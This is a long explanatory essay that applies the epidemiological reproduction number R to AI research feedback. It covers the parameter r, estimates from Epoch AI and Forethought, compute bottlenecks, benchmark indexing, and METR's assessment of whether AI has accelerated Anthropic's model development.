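Manley, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Combining models to generate a consensus effective reproduction number R*, describe the British procedure. Each week, modellers submitted their estimates and met to discuss them, excluding a model only if it had a clear error or behaved in a way nobody could justify. A random-effects meta-analysis, which allows for real differences between models, then combined the remaining estimates with equal weights. The government published the result as a range, rounded outwards to one decimal place.

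An ensemble limits the damage from one bad model. The meetings probably helped too, since modellers had to explain why their results differed. But averaging reduces only the errors that differ between methods. Suppose that the n methods in an ensemble each have an independent error with standard deviation u, and all share an error with standard deviation s. The standard deviation of their average is

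$$\sqrt{s^2 + \frac{u^2}{n}}$$

With eight methods, a u of 0.05 and an s of 0.10, this is about 0.10, almost all of it from the shared error. Someone who judged the error only by how closely the eight estimates agreed would calculate 0.05/√8, or about 0.02, and give a 95% interval of ±0.03 when it should be ±0.20.

The methods are likely to share errors when they use the same case counts and similar generation intervals. *Interoperability of statistical models in pandemic preparedness* (Nicholson, Blangiardo and colleagues, 2021) describes the British average as having "unclear statistical properties" and notes that nobody has settled which models to include or how to weight them. Giving more weight to models with narrow uncertainty intervals would be a mistake, because overconfident models would then count most. Weighting by past accuracy is difficult because nobody knows the true R.

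Using different data helps more, but averaging the resulting estimates, like fitting a joint model, can hide a real conflict between the data sources. On one of the dates that Manley and colleagues examined, models using only cases gave an R of 0.98 to 1.15, while those using only hospital data gave 0.80 to 0.93. These ranges don't overlap, so the separate estimates should be reported alongside the average.

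Another option is to combine the evidence before calculating R. Brockhaus and colleagues point to a method for R₀ that pools growth rate estimates and generation interval estimates separately, and suggest extending it to R. This makes the assumptions behind the combined estimate clear, though it can't correct a bias in the case data.

### What a published estimate should state

A number such as "R is 1.08" is almost impossible to judge. An invented bulletin shows what a reader needs:

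> On 1 June, R was 1.08 (95% interval 0.98 to 1.18), with a 93% probability of being above one. This is the instantaneous R for people infected in the seven days ending on that date. We calculated it on 14 June with EpiEstim, using positive tests, a correction for late reports and an average delay of eight days from infection to test. We assumed a mean generation interval of 5 days with a standard deviation of 2 days, based on a household study from last winter. The interval allows for late reports but not for changes in testing. A testing centre opened on 28 May, so the estimate may be too high. Over the past year, our estimates at this stage changed by 0.05 on average, and 88% of their intervals contained the estimate published 70 days later.

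The dates matter because software packages differ in how they date an estimate, and their documentation is often unclear about this. Participants in the workshop described by Milando and colleagues found that results from different packages sometimes lagged each other in ways they couldn't explain. The report proposes standard output formats and a checklist of each package's features, which would make such bulletins easier to produce and compare.

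The agency should label any part of the curve that is mostly a forecast, as some of the German teams did. It should also give the date of the source for its generation interval, because many COVID-19 estimates still used intervals from early 2020 long after new variants had replaced the original virus.

The bulletin should also give the number of new cases and hospital admissions, because an R of 1.08 is much more urgent when hospitals are nearly full than when they have few patients.

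## What would correspond to the reproduction number in AI research

Health agencies track infections because each one can cause more. Improvements in AI can also cause more improvements, because AI systems now do part of the research that produces their successors. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes how better AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, which then builds still better AI systems. Older technologies have had similar feedback. Better computer chips, for example, run better tools for designing chips. It is an open question whether the feedback in AI could become strong enough for progress to keep speeding up without more people or computing power.

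*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from Forethought, a nonprofit that studies the effects of advanced AI, uses a toy example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double the efficiency of the software, so the same computers can then run two AI researchers. This first doubling takes 2 months. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need 3 months, and if the one after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need 4.5 months. Progress slows even though the number of researchers keeps growing.

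Now suppose each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last. The doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.1 months and so on, and infinitely many would fit into 8 months, though real software would reach some limit first. Ideas get harder to find in both versions, and the outcome depends on whether the number of papers needed grows faster than the number of researchers.

### Where the threshold comes from

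Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, from a research group that tracks trends in AI, applies a standard economic model of innovation to software. Let A be software efficiency, the amount of AI work that a given amount of computing power (compute) can do, and let L be research input. Then

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta\, L^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$$

The left-hand side is the growth rate of A, and θ is a constant that sets the overall pace. λ describes how strongly progress responds to research input. It is usually below one because people working in parallel duplicate some effort. β describes how fast progress gets harder as A rises. If L stays the same, growth slows as A rises, so a company that relies on human researchers has to keep hiring to maintain its pace.

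Suppose that AI takes over all of the research and runs on a fixed amount of compute. Doubling A then doubles the research input, so L equals A times a constant, c. Putting this into the equation gives

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta\, c^{\lambda} A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

The AI research feedback parameter, r, is the ratio λ/β. As A rises, the growth rate rises if r is above one and falls if r is below one.

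With a β of 1 and an r of 1.2, the growth rate is proportional to A to the power 0.2, so it doubles each time A rises 32-fold (32 to the power 0.2 is 2). With an r of 0.8, the growth rate halves with each 32-fold rise. The table uses an initial growth rate that would double A every six months if the rate stayed constant.

| r | Time for A to double | Time for A to rise 32-fold | Growth rate by then |
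|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6.4 months | 3.6 years | Half |
| 1 | 6.0 months | 2.5 years | Unchanged |
| 1.2 | 5.6 months | 1.8 years | Double |

The three cases end up far apart, but for the first doubling they differ by less than a month.

We can use the same model to estimate r while people still do the research. The growth rate of A stays constant only if λ times the growth rate of L equals β times the growth rate of A. During steady progress, r is therefore the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of L. If research input doubles once a year and efficiency doubles 1.2 times a year, r is 1.2. r is also roughly the number of times efficiency doubles each time cumulative research doubles.

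### How r compares with R

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) defines a "recursive reproduction number" for AI research, which is the closest published parallel to R. It is the strength of the feedback divided by the rate at which research gets harder. In the simple model above, it equals r.

The thing that reproduces is a lead in A. Suppose a laboratory finds an extra trick today that puts A 1% ahead of where it would otherwise be. If r is 1.2 and β is 1, the lead will grow to 2% by the time A has risen 32-fold. If r is 0.8 instead, the lead will shrink to 0.5%. Burtsev also allows for gains that are lost in testing or never reach the next model. If half of the feedback is lost this way, an r of 1.6 gives a recursive reproduction number of 0.8.

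However, an R above one means that infections grow, while an r above one means that growth itself speeds up. An epidemic with an R of 0.7 is dying out, but AI with an r of 0.7 keeps improving, possibly very fast. In an example from Forethought, the first doubling takes a month and each later one takes 35% longer than the last, yet software still becomes about 30 times better in less than a year.

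On a logarithmic chart, the curve of infections rises when R is above one, while the curve of A bends upwards when r is above one. To estimate r, an analyst therefore needs the curve's second derivative, which noise distorts much more than it distorts the slope.

R is also a ratio of counts, today's infections divided by Λ, and the number of infections determines how precise the estimate can be. In AI research, improvements have no natural unit, and nobody can count how many later improvements came from an earlier one. Instead, r is a ratio of two parameters in a model, so an estimate of r is only as reliable as the model.

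AI research has no fixed generation interval either. An improvement feeds back only after researchers have tested it, trained a new model with it and put that model to work. Nobody has measured how long this takes across many improvements, and the time could shrink as progress speeds up. Burtsev assumes six months. As in an epidemic, the delay limits the speed of growth but doesn't change the threshold. With a recursive reproduction number of 1.2 and a six-month delay, a lead can grow by at most a factor of 1.2 every six months, however much research the laboratory does. Forethought similarly argues that long training runs would delay an acceleration without preventing it, provided companies use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next run.

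R falls as people become immune, and r should similarly fall as software approaches its limits. An r above one today would therefore not imply endless acceleration.

### Why a speed-up is not enough

Suppose a company's research labour rises fourfold overnight, with a λ of 0.5 and a β of 1. The pace of progress doubles, because 4 to the power 0.5 is 2. If labour then stays at the new level, the pace falls back to its old value by the time A has doubled. Despite the temporary speed-up, r was only 0.5 throughout. Similarly, when a plane full of infected travellers lands in a country, infections jump but R stays the same.

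Full automation of AI research would probably bring a large jump of this kind. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) assumes that software progress would immediately become 2 to 32 times faster, with a median of 8, and treats this initial speed-up separately from r. Conversely, Burtsev points out that acceleration can be too slow to notice just above the threshold. So the speed-ups that AI companies have measured don't by themselves show that r is above one.

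### What the estimates say

Epoch AI's best data comes from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Its developers estimate how much each change improves the program's play, and Epoch AI converted these gains into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect. Epoch AI measured research input by the number of tests that developers ran on proposed changes. This gave an r of 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, so the threshold is only slightly more than one standard error away.

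For four other kinds of software, Epoch AI used the number of people publishing relevant papers as the research input. The central estimates of r were 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for computer vision, 1.6 for reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve logical satisfiability problems. None of the four is significantly above one, and each is based on a single average rate of progress over several years. The derivation above requires the efficiency of running AI, but the computer vision data measures the efficiency of training it. For comparison, economists have estimated an r of about 0.3 for the whole US economy.

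Forethought started from the vision estimate and adjusted it step by step to describe a world where AI does all AI research with a fixed amount of compute.

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Computer vision estimate | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also makes models more capable | 2.8 |
| Further gains after the main training run, such as fine-tuning | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
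| No new hardware scales to find algorithms for | 1.7 |
| Easy improvements run out by about 2030 | 1.2 |

The adjustments are large, and several are mostly guesswork. For the first, Forethought doubled r as a compromise between a factor of 1.7 from small experiments and 2.5 from studies of human productivity. Using 1.7 would lower the final result to about 1.0. Forethought's range of 0.4 to 3.6 is the median divided and multiplied by three, and Forethought puts the probability of an r above one at about 60%.

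Even an r of 1.2 could mean very slow acceleration. Forethought's median assumptions give λ = 0.3 and β = 0.25, so the growth rate is proportional to A to the power 0.05. That rate would double only after A had risen about a million-fold, and Forethought expects r to fall below one well before then. In the median case, nearly all of the speed-up therefore comes from the initial jump.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses newer data on the efficiency of running language models, which is closer to what the derivation requires. Efficiency grew at a continuous rate of about 0.92 a year and research staff at about 0.86, which gives an r of 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

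He also objects that the simple model assumes enough weak researchers can match a brilliant one. In his version, AI must also learn to do the remaining human tasks fast enough, a second condition with its own threshold of one. His estimate for it is 3.45, above that threshold, so efficiency is the more likely obstacle. Both conditions held in 49% of his simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, since the result depends on the ranges he chose for the inputs.

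### Problems with measuring research input

All of these estimates compare two uncertain growth rates. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists estimates of software progress that range from 1.5-fold a year, for the main training run of small models, to tenfold a year for everything. If research input triples every year, r is about 0.4 using the first figure and 2.1 using the second.

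Research input is just as hard to measure. Counting authors treats a student and a leading scientist as equal, and misses ideas borrowed from other fields. Counting a company's employees includes its sales staff. One reply is that only the growth of the input matters. If researchers always make up 40% of employees, the total grows as fast as the number of researchers, and the estimate of r is still correct. For the same reason, the share of infections that are reported cancels out of R if it stays constant.

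As with testing, estimates become biased when the share of research input being measured changes. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's report from July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The number of employees doesn't include this AI labour, so an analyst who used it to measure research input would underestimate the input's growth and overestimate r. Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, conclude that the data and assumptions behind the debate are less reliable than most people realise. Tadepalli lists their central estimate of r for language models as 1.89.

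### Whether compute would be a bottleneck

The derivation assumed that doubling AI labour doubles research input. But researchers also need compute to run experiments. If compute is fixed, a million AI researchers may spend most of their time waiting for results.

Economists often describe such limits with a formula that combines labour and compute, C:

$$F = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}C^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

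When ρ is negative, neither input can fully replace the other. Suppose both inputs start at 1, so that F is also 1, and ρ is −0.2. As labour alone grows without limit, the first term shrinks to zero and F approaches ½ to the power −5, or 32. Tom Davidson writes in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* that with this value of ρ, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would make software progress only about 30 times faster. That would still be a very large increase, but it could not sustain an acceleration.

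Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily compute can replace labour, using 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As compute gets cheaper relative to wages, companies should buy more of it per employee, and the elasticity of substitution measures how strongly they respond. If the elasticity is above one, labour can make up for a shortage of compute, and an r above one is enough for progress to accelerate. If it is below one and compute is fixed, extra labour eventually stops helping. Progress then accelerates only if β is negative, meaning that each discovery makes the next one easier. In that case human research alone would also accelerate, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

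Their first model gave an elasticity of 2.58. Their second model uses the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. These experiments get more expensive as the models grow, and the estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that labour can't replace experiments at all.

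The same data thus supports opposite conclusions, and the most important part of it, the split of compute between research and training, is also the weakest. Whitfill and Wu had one report on how OpenAI divided its compute in 2024, and assumed that every company used a third as much compute for research as for training in every year. This assumption holds the number of large experiments constant, so the data can't show what happens when that number changes.

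Forethought gives several reasons why compute may matter less than it seems. Experiments need less compute when software is more efficient. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute, so small experiments can sometimes replace large ones. AI researchers with plenty of time could also catch bugs before running an experiment, stop it as soon as the result is clear, or work on methods that need little compute.

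The first reply fails if experiments have to grow along with the largest models. Whitfill and Wu point out that better algorithms increase the effective compute for training and for experiments equally, so the number of large experiments stays the same. Small experiments may also miss the most valuable ideas. Josephson reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the improvements that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and validate. However, Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found such improvements because their compute was growing, and that they might have looked for other kinds if it had been fixed.

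Past data can't easily settle this, because compute and labour grew together, but they suggest that estimates of r from those years are too high for a world with fixed compute. Forethought's two hardware adjustments, which together reduce r from 4 to 1.7, are one guess at the size of the overestimate.

### Several linked sectors

Compute is unlikely to stay fixed in practice, since better AI could also help design chips and earn the money to buy them. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), a US National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, derives a condition for several linked sectors. Growth becomes explosive if technological feedback between sectors and economic feedback from higher output to more research together outweigh diminishing returns.

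Cunningham and colleagues restate the condition using a matrix of how much an improvement in each sector adds to progress in that sector and the others. Suppose there are two sectors, software and chips, and a 1% improvement in either one raises monthly progress by 0.7% in the same sector and by 0.4% in the other. If only software improves by 1%, its monthly progress rises by 0.7%, so its growth rate falls. If both improve by 1%, monthly progress rises by 1.1% in both, and growth speeds up. The condition is that the matrix's largest eigenvalue, here 1.1, exceeds one. Epidemiologists use the same kind of calculation to find R for groups that infect each other. Burtsev applies it to AI companies and finds that sharing ideas can take a group of laboratories over the threshold even if none of them would cross it alone.

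In a simulation by Davidson and colleagues, automating all software research and only 5% of the work in other sectors led to infinite growth within six years. An r slightly below one for software would therefore not rule out an acceleration. Such an acceleration would probably be slower than one driven by software alone, because factories and power stations take time to build.

### The feedback before full automation

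AI does not yet do all AI research, so doubling A does not double research input. If doubling A raises research input by only half a doubling, r has to exceed 2 for progress to accelerate. The strength of today's feedback is r multiplied by the number of doublings of research input that each doubling of A produces.

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate it using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that combines many benchmarks. They take r to be about one, because software efficiency and research input have both roughly tripled each year. They also estimate that the ECI rises by 6.5 points each time efficiency grows 2.7-fold. Each point would then have to raise research effort by 1/6.5, or about 15%, for the acceleration to sustain itself.

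Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released in 2026, scores 16 points more than the company's model from February 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no measurable help. Anthropic's staff later said that AI had made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely an overestimate, but even if it were accurate, productivity would have risen by only 9% per point. The feedback would then have about 0.6 times the required strength. This is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think that each point has recently been adding more to productivity than before. Like an estimate of R from a long window, the average would be slow to show a recent rise.

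## Measuring the pace of AI progress from late and uneven data

Any estimate of the feedback requires an estimate of how fast AI is improving, which corresponds to an epidemic's growth rate. Analysts have to infer this pace from test scores, which have many of the same faults as case reports and are far scarcer. A health agency may count hundreds of cases a day, while an AI company may release only a handful of models in a year.

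### Models that outsiders have not seen

AI companies use new models internally before releasing them, and some models are never released. As Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, a model can be helping to build its successor while the public record still ends with its predecessor. Public data on AI progress is therefore right-truncated, like recent case counts.

Suppose a company's models gain 15 points a year on some scale until October 2025 and 29 points a year after that, and that the company releases each model three months after its staff start using it. An outsider who looks at the past year of releases in October 2026 sees three months of progress at the old pace and nine months at the new one, or 25.5 points in total. The pace seems to have risen 1.7-fold, but it rose 1.9-fold.

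A shrinking release delay can instead make progress look faster than it is. A company that cuts its delay from six months to three over a year releases 15 months of progress in 12 months, so its pace appears 25% too high.

More frequent releases can have a similar effect. If capabilities rise by 15 points a year and a new model comes out every six months, the best available model is on average three months, or nearly 4 points, behind current research. With monthly releases, it is less than 1 point behind. Switching to monthly releases therefore adds about 3 points to the public curve even if research is no faster. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) avoids this problem in one version of its data by drawing a straight line between successive record-setting models, instead of assuming that nothing improves until the next release.

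Health agencies can fill in missing cases because they know from thousands of earlier cases how long reports take. A nowcast of AI progress would be hard to make, though, because companies decide when to release each model, and the ones they hold back may be the most capable. The better remedy is to get scores for unreleased models and date every model by when most of the company's staff could use it, much as epidemiologists date cases by when symptoms began instead of when they were reported. This still leaves out the time between a discovery and the first model trained with it, which corresponds to the incubation period.

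### When the tests change

Most AI benchmarks are fixed sets of tasks with a maximum score of 100%. As models approach that score, the benchmark saturates, meaning it no longer separates good models from better ones.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for the software tasks that the model completes about half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Time horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year, so this interval covers about two years of progress. Few of METR's tasks were long enough to challenge the model, and for many of the long ones METR had only guessed how long a human would take. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues were warning in *AI R&D-relevant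 model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

Replacing a saturated benchmark is like opening a new testing centre, because results from before and after the change aren't comparable. Changing the rules of an existing benchmark also makes its scores incomparable. For example, a model that solves a task on 30% of attempts will succeed at least once in five attempts 83% of the time, if the attempts are independent. An analyst who didn't know that the rules had changed from one attempt to five would mistake the higher score for a large jump in ability.

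A slower change comes from what companies train their models to do. Computers can check answers in programming and mathematics, which makes both subjects convenient for benchmarks and well suited to reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards correct answers. If companies concentrate on these tasks more each year, benchmark scores will rise faster than general ability, just as reported cases rise faster than infections while testing expands.

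### Joining benchmarks into one scale

A capability index such as the ECI is meant to keep one scale going while the benchmarks come and go. It uses item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. Each model has an ability, θ, and each question has a difficulty, b. The probability of a correct answer is

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

where a, the discrimination, describes how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty gets the question right half the time. With an a of 1, a model one unit above the difficulty succeeds 73% of the time, and a model three units above it 95% of the time.

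Suppose three models come out a year apart, and only the second is tested on both an old benchmark and a new one. All questions in a benchmark are equally difficult, and the old benchmark has a difficulty of zero.

| Model | Old benchmark | New benchmark | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 88% | | 2 |
| B | 95% | 27% | 3 |
| C | | 73% | 5 |

Model B is three units above the old benchmark and one unit below the new one, so the new benchmark's difficulty must be 4. Model C is one unit above the new benchmark, so its ability is 5. The index can compare models A and C even though they were never tested on the same benchmark.

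This method handles replaced benchmarks, but its accuracy depends on the models that took both tests. Progress in the table doubles, from one unit in the first year to two in the second. If model B had scored 98% on the old benchmark instead of 95%, its ability would be 4, the new benchmark's difficulty 5 and model C's ability 6. Progress would then be two units in both years, with no acceleration. On a benchmark with 100 questions, a score near 95% has a standard deviation of about two percentage points from chance alone. Links through nearly saturated benchmarks are therefore weak, but they get stronger when more models have taken both tests.

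An index also has no natural unit. Epoch AI sets its mathematics index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. That choice doesn't affect whether progress appears to have sped up, because it stretches the whole scale evenly. Stretching some parts of the scale more than others can affect this, and the right spacing between the easy and hard parts depends on assumptions about task difficulty.

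An index also misses abilities that its benchmarks don't test. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from ECI scores with the horizons that OpenAI and Google measured on internal work. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant gap would not distort the measured pace, for the same reason that constant ascertainment cancels out of R. But Naam finds that the gap is growing, so progress on real work is slower than progress on the benchmarks.

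Anthropic's internal version of the index, the AECI, covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. According to a page of notes titled *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the AECI's links to Epoch AI's public data are sparse, so a model's AECI score isn't comparable with its public ECI score, and only changes within each index mean much.

### Which curve fits best

In April 2026, Epoch AI tested whether capabilities had accelerated using four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, its own index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning tasks.

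For each measure, the researchers fitted eight curves, ranging from a single straight line, the slowest, to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a definite date, the fastest. The others included a line with one bend, an exponential, and a pair of separate lines, one for models that write out long reasoning before answering and one for models that don't. The researchers fitted each curve to the early data, predicted the next six months and recorded the error, then added one more data point and repeated the process. A curve that is too flexible predicts poorly in this test even if it fits the past data closely.

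Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Separate lines for reasoning models and other models fit best overall, with reasoning models jumping to a higher level and then improving two to three times as fast as the others. Progress on the fourth measure, WeirdML, followed a single line. WeirdML allows only five attempts and no outside tools, so recent training may have helped less. However, the data covered only about a year of models that predate reasoning models, which makes a change hard to detect.

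The finding that progress sped up is fairly solid, because it held for four ways of preparing the data. The shape of the speed-up is much less certain. Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well as the two straight lines, and Epoch AI concludes that it can't determine a precise growth rate. The two lines describe a single change of pace, whereas an r above one implies a pace that keeps rising, as in a hyperbola. A few years of scores aren't yet enough to distinguish the two.

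The comparison also had an advantage over real-time analysis. Epoch AI seems to have calculated each model's score once, using results from later models too, so even the early forecasts started from scores closer to smoothed estimates than to filtered ones.

### Whose progress is it?

Epoch AI's curves pool the companies, usually by tracking the best model from any of them. This can hide a change at a company that is behind. Suppose the leader is at 150 points and gains 15 a year, while a rival at 140 starts to gain 30 a year. The rival needs eight months to catch up, and until then the curve keeps rising at 15 points a year.

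Something like this may have happened. In a 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist separates the ECI by company and finds that the 2024 speed-up was almost entirely OpenAI's. Anthropic's pace also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. OpenAI usually had the industry's best model after the first change, and Anthropic has since overtaken it. On this reading, each company sped up once, and the industry's pace didn't double twice. The data for each company is sparse, so the dates are approximate.

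Pooling can also show an acceleration when no single company's growth has sped up. Todd gives an example from revenue in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* The combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Yet OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. The total grew faster because Anthropic came to make up a larger share of it. The national R in the example of the city and the town rose above one for the same reason.

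### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

Separate data for one company, including its unreleased models, would avoid several of these problems. METR got such data from Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

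METR had limited access. It could not try the unreleased models, and Anthropic could decline individual requests. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) also notes that much of the evidence concerned tasks with clear answers.

METR mainly compared the slope of the AECI before and after October 2025, dating each model by when most Anthropic employees could use it. The index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as it had between March 2024 and that date, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

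The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, as Brinsa explains, and not the choice of models or the assumptions behind the scale. When METR tried other assumptions, including different distributions of task difficulty, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The published intervals for R in Germany had the same weakness.

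Including models from all developers reduced the ratio to 1.4. To explain the difference, METR suggests that the scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. If nostalgebraist is right, including other developers would lower the ratio even without these effects, because OpenAI had already sped up during much of the baseline period.

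*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that adding recent internal models raised the ratio from about 1.7 to 1.9. The internal models mattered more for the shape of the curve. The publicly known models were consistent with a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, a much stronger model that Anthropic announced in April 2026, followed by progress at the old pace. The later internal models don't fit that pattern.

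There may still have been a jump as well as a faster trend. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redraws METR's graph with a jump at Mythos and finds that the slope afterwards was 1.63 times the slope before. Starting the faster trend ten weeks later, to allow time for the new model to affect research, gives a ratio of 1.69.

| Analysis | Pace relative to before |
|---|---|
| METR, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
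| METR, other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, all developers | 1.4 |
| Without the latest internal models | about 1.7 |
| dprkay, with a jump at Mythos | 1.63 |
| dprkay, with a jump and a ten-week wait | 1.69 |

All of these are above one, so Anthropic's measured progress likely sped up. It is much less clear whether it doubled, partly because a relatively slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could make the later rise look larger.

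The start date matters even more when the period after it is short. When Anthropic fitted two lines to its index in April 2026, a break at Claude Opus 4.5 gave a ratio of 1.86. A break at Opus 4.6, the next Opus model, gave 4.28, because the second line then covered only about two months and ended with Mythos. A short window for estimating R involves the same trade-off, but with hundreds of infections rather than a few models.

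METR also used evidence other than the index. Most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but said that 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. METR could still say which of its conclusions depended on redacted material, and it published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss.

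Outsiders can therefore redraw the AECI graph, as dprkay did, but they can't check the judgment METR based on the hidden evidence. Seeing that evidence might not settle the matter either, since METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Readers would be in a similar position if a health agency published R but kept most of its case data secret.

### Calling the threshold

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for dramatically faster progress due to AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the threshold's two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI must be a plausible cause. Because the threshold concerns pace, it resembles a health agency's limit for the growth rate more than an R of one, and a company could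 cross it with an r well below one.

In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found the report's conclusion inadequately supported. METR considered the staff survey behind it weak evidence, partly because of its small sample.

Anthropic's next risk report, in August, said publicly that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite. According to Brinsa, it gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also described a factor above two as plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". With this much uncertainty, the difference between 1.97 and 2 is no more meaningful than the difference between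 R estimates of 0.99 and 1.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Anthropic had by then written in its filing for a stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concluded on 6 November that Anthropic had already crossed it. Anthropic said in an amended filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold, and based this on what it expected from future models "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

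If METR's suspicion about the July models is correct, the call came at least 118 days after the crossing. In the earlier Italian example, the rise in R took 17 to 54 days to detect, partly because reports arrived late. Anthropic had its own scores all along, so its delay came mainly from deciding what they meant and what to publish. Outsiders had to wait for both the models and the decision.

The delay was also long relative to the pace of progress. If the AECI rises by 29 points a year, roughly the recent trend in dprkay's graphs, it gains about 9 points in 118 days. At the old pace, it would gain just over half as much.

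A rule that weighs the harm of a missed rise against the harm of a false alarm, like the one for epidemics, would probably have led to an earlier call. If METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is taken at face value, there is a roughly 40% chance that the pace had at least doubled. That would be enough if a missed rise did four times as much harm as a false alarm, though it is far below the 95% that a scientist might want before announcing a discovery. The calculation uses October data and METR's baseline, which may differ from the one in Anthropic's policy, so it can't show what Anthropic should have concluded in August. But it suggests that an early-warning threshold is of limited use if the company waits for the central estimate to reach it.

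Because Anthropic's policy counts expected progress, the company could reach its judgment without determining whether the pace had already doubled. Acting on a forecast is reasonable for an early warning, but it does not establish when the pace crossed the threshold. If the observed pace was still below the threshold in November, the judgment came early, like the two Italian alarms that came several days before R rose above one.

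## Separating feedback from other causes, and how soon a crossing could show

Anthropic's measured progress became about twice as fast after October 2025. The cause could be feedback, with AI doing more of the research that improves AI, but it could also be more compute or a training method that happened to start producing gains. The scores would look much the same in all three cases, so people have mostly argued about other evidence.

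METR guesses that AI causes most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. If Anthropic's pace is 1.9 times what it was, AI accounts for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and without AI the pace would be about 1.2 times what it was. Bot Mutiny reports that METR calls this judgment substantially uncertain and thinks other factors probably influenced the initial speed-up in late 2025.

Most of the reasoning behind the 80% is redacted, and the public parts are mixed. METR quotes 11 Anthropic researchers, and dprkay notes that two of them mentioned hiring, one as the biggest factor. Anthropic redacted another researcher's preferred explanation, which didn't involve AI.

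METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause, but a one-off jump is harder to rule out. Todd points out that Claude Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggests it is about five times as large. A jump like that brings future gains forward, but a company can't repeat it every few months. Staff would also be more productive with a better model, so scores and productivity would rise together even if neither was feeding back into research.

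### More compute for experiments

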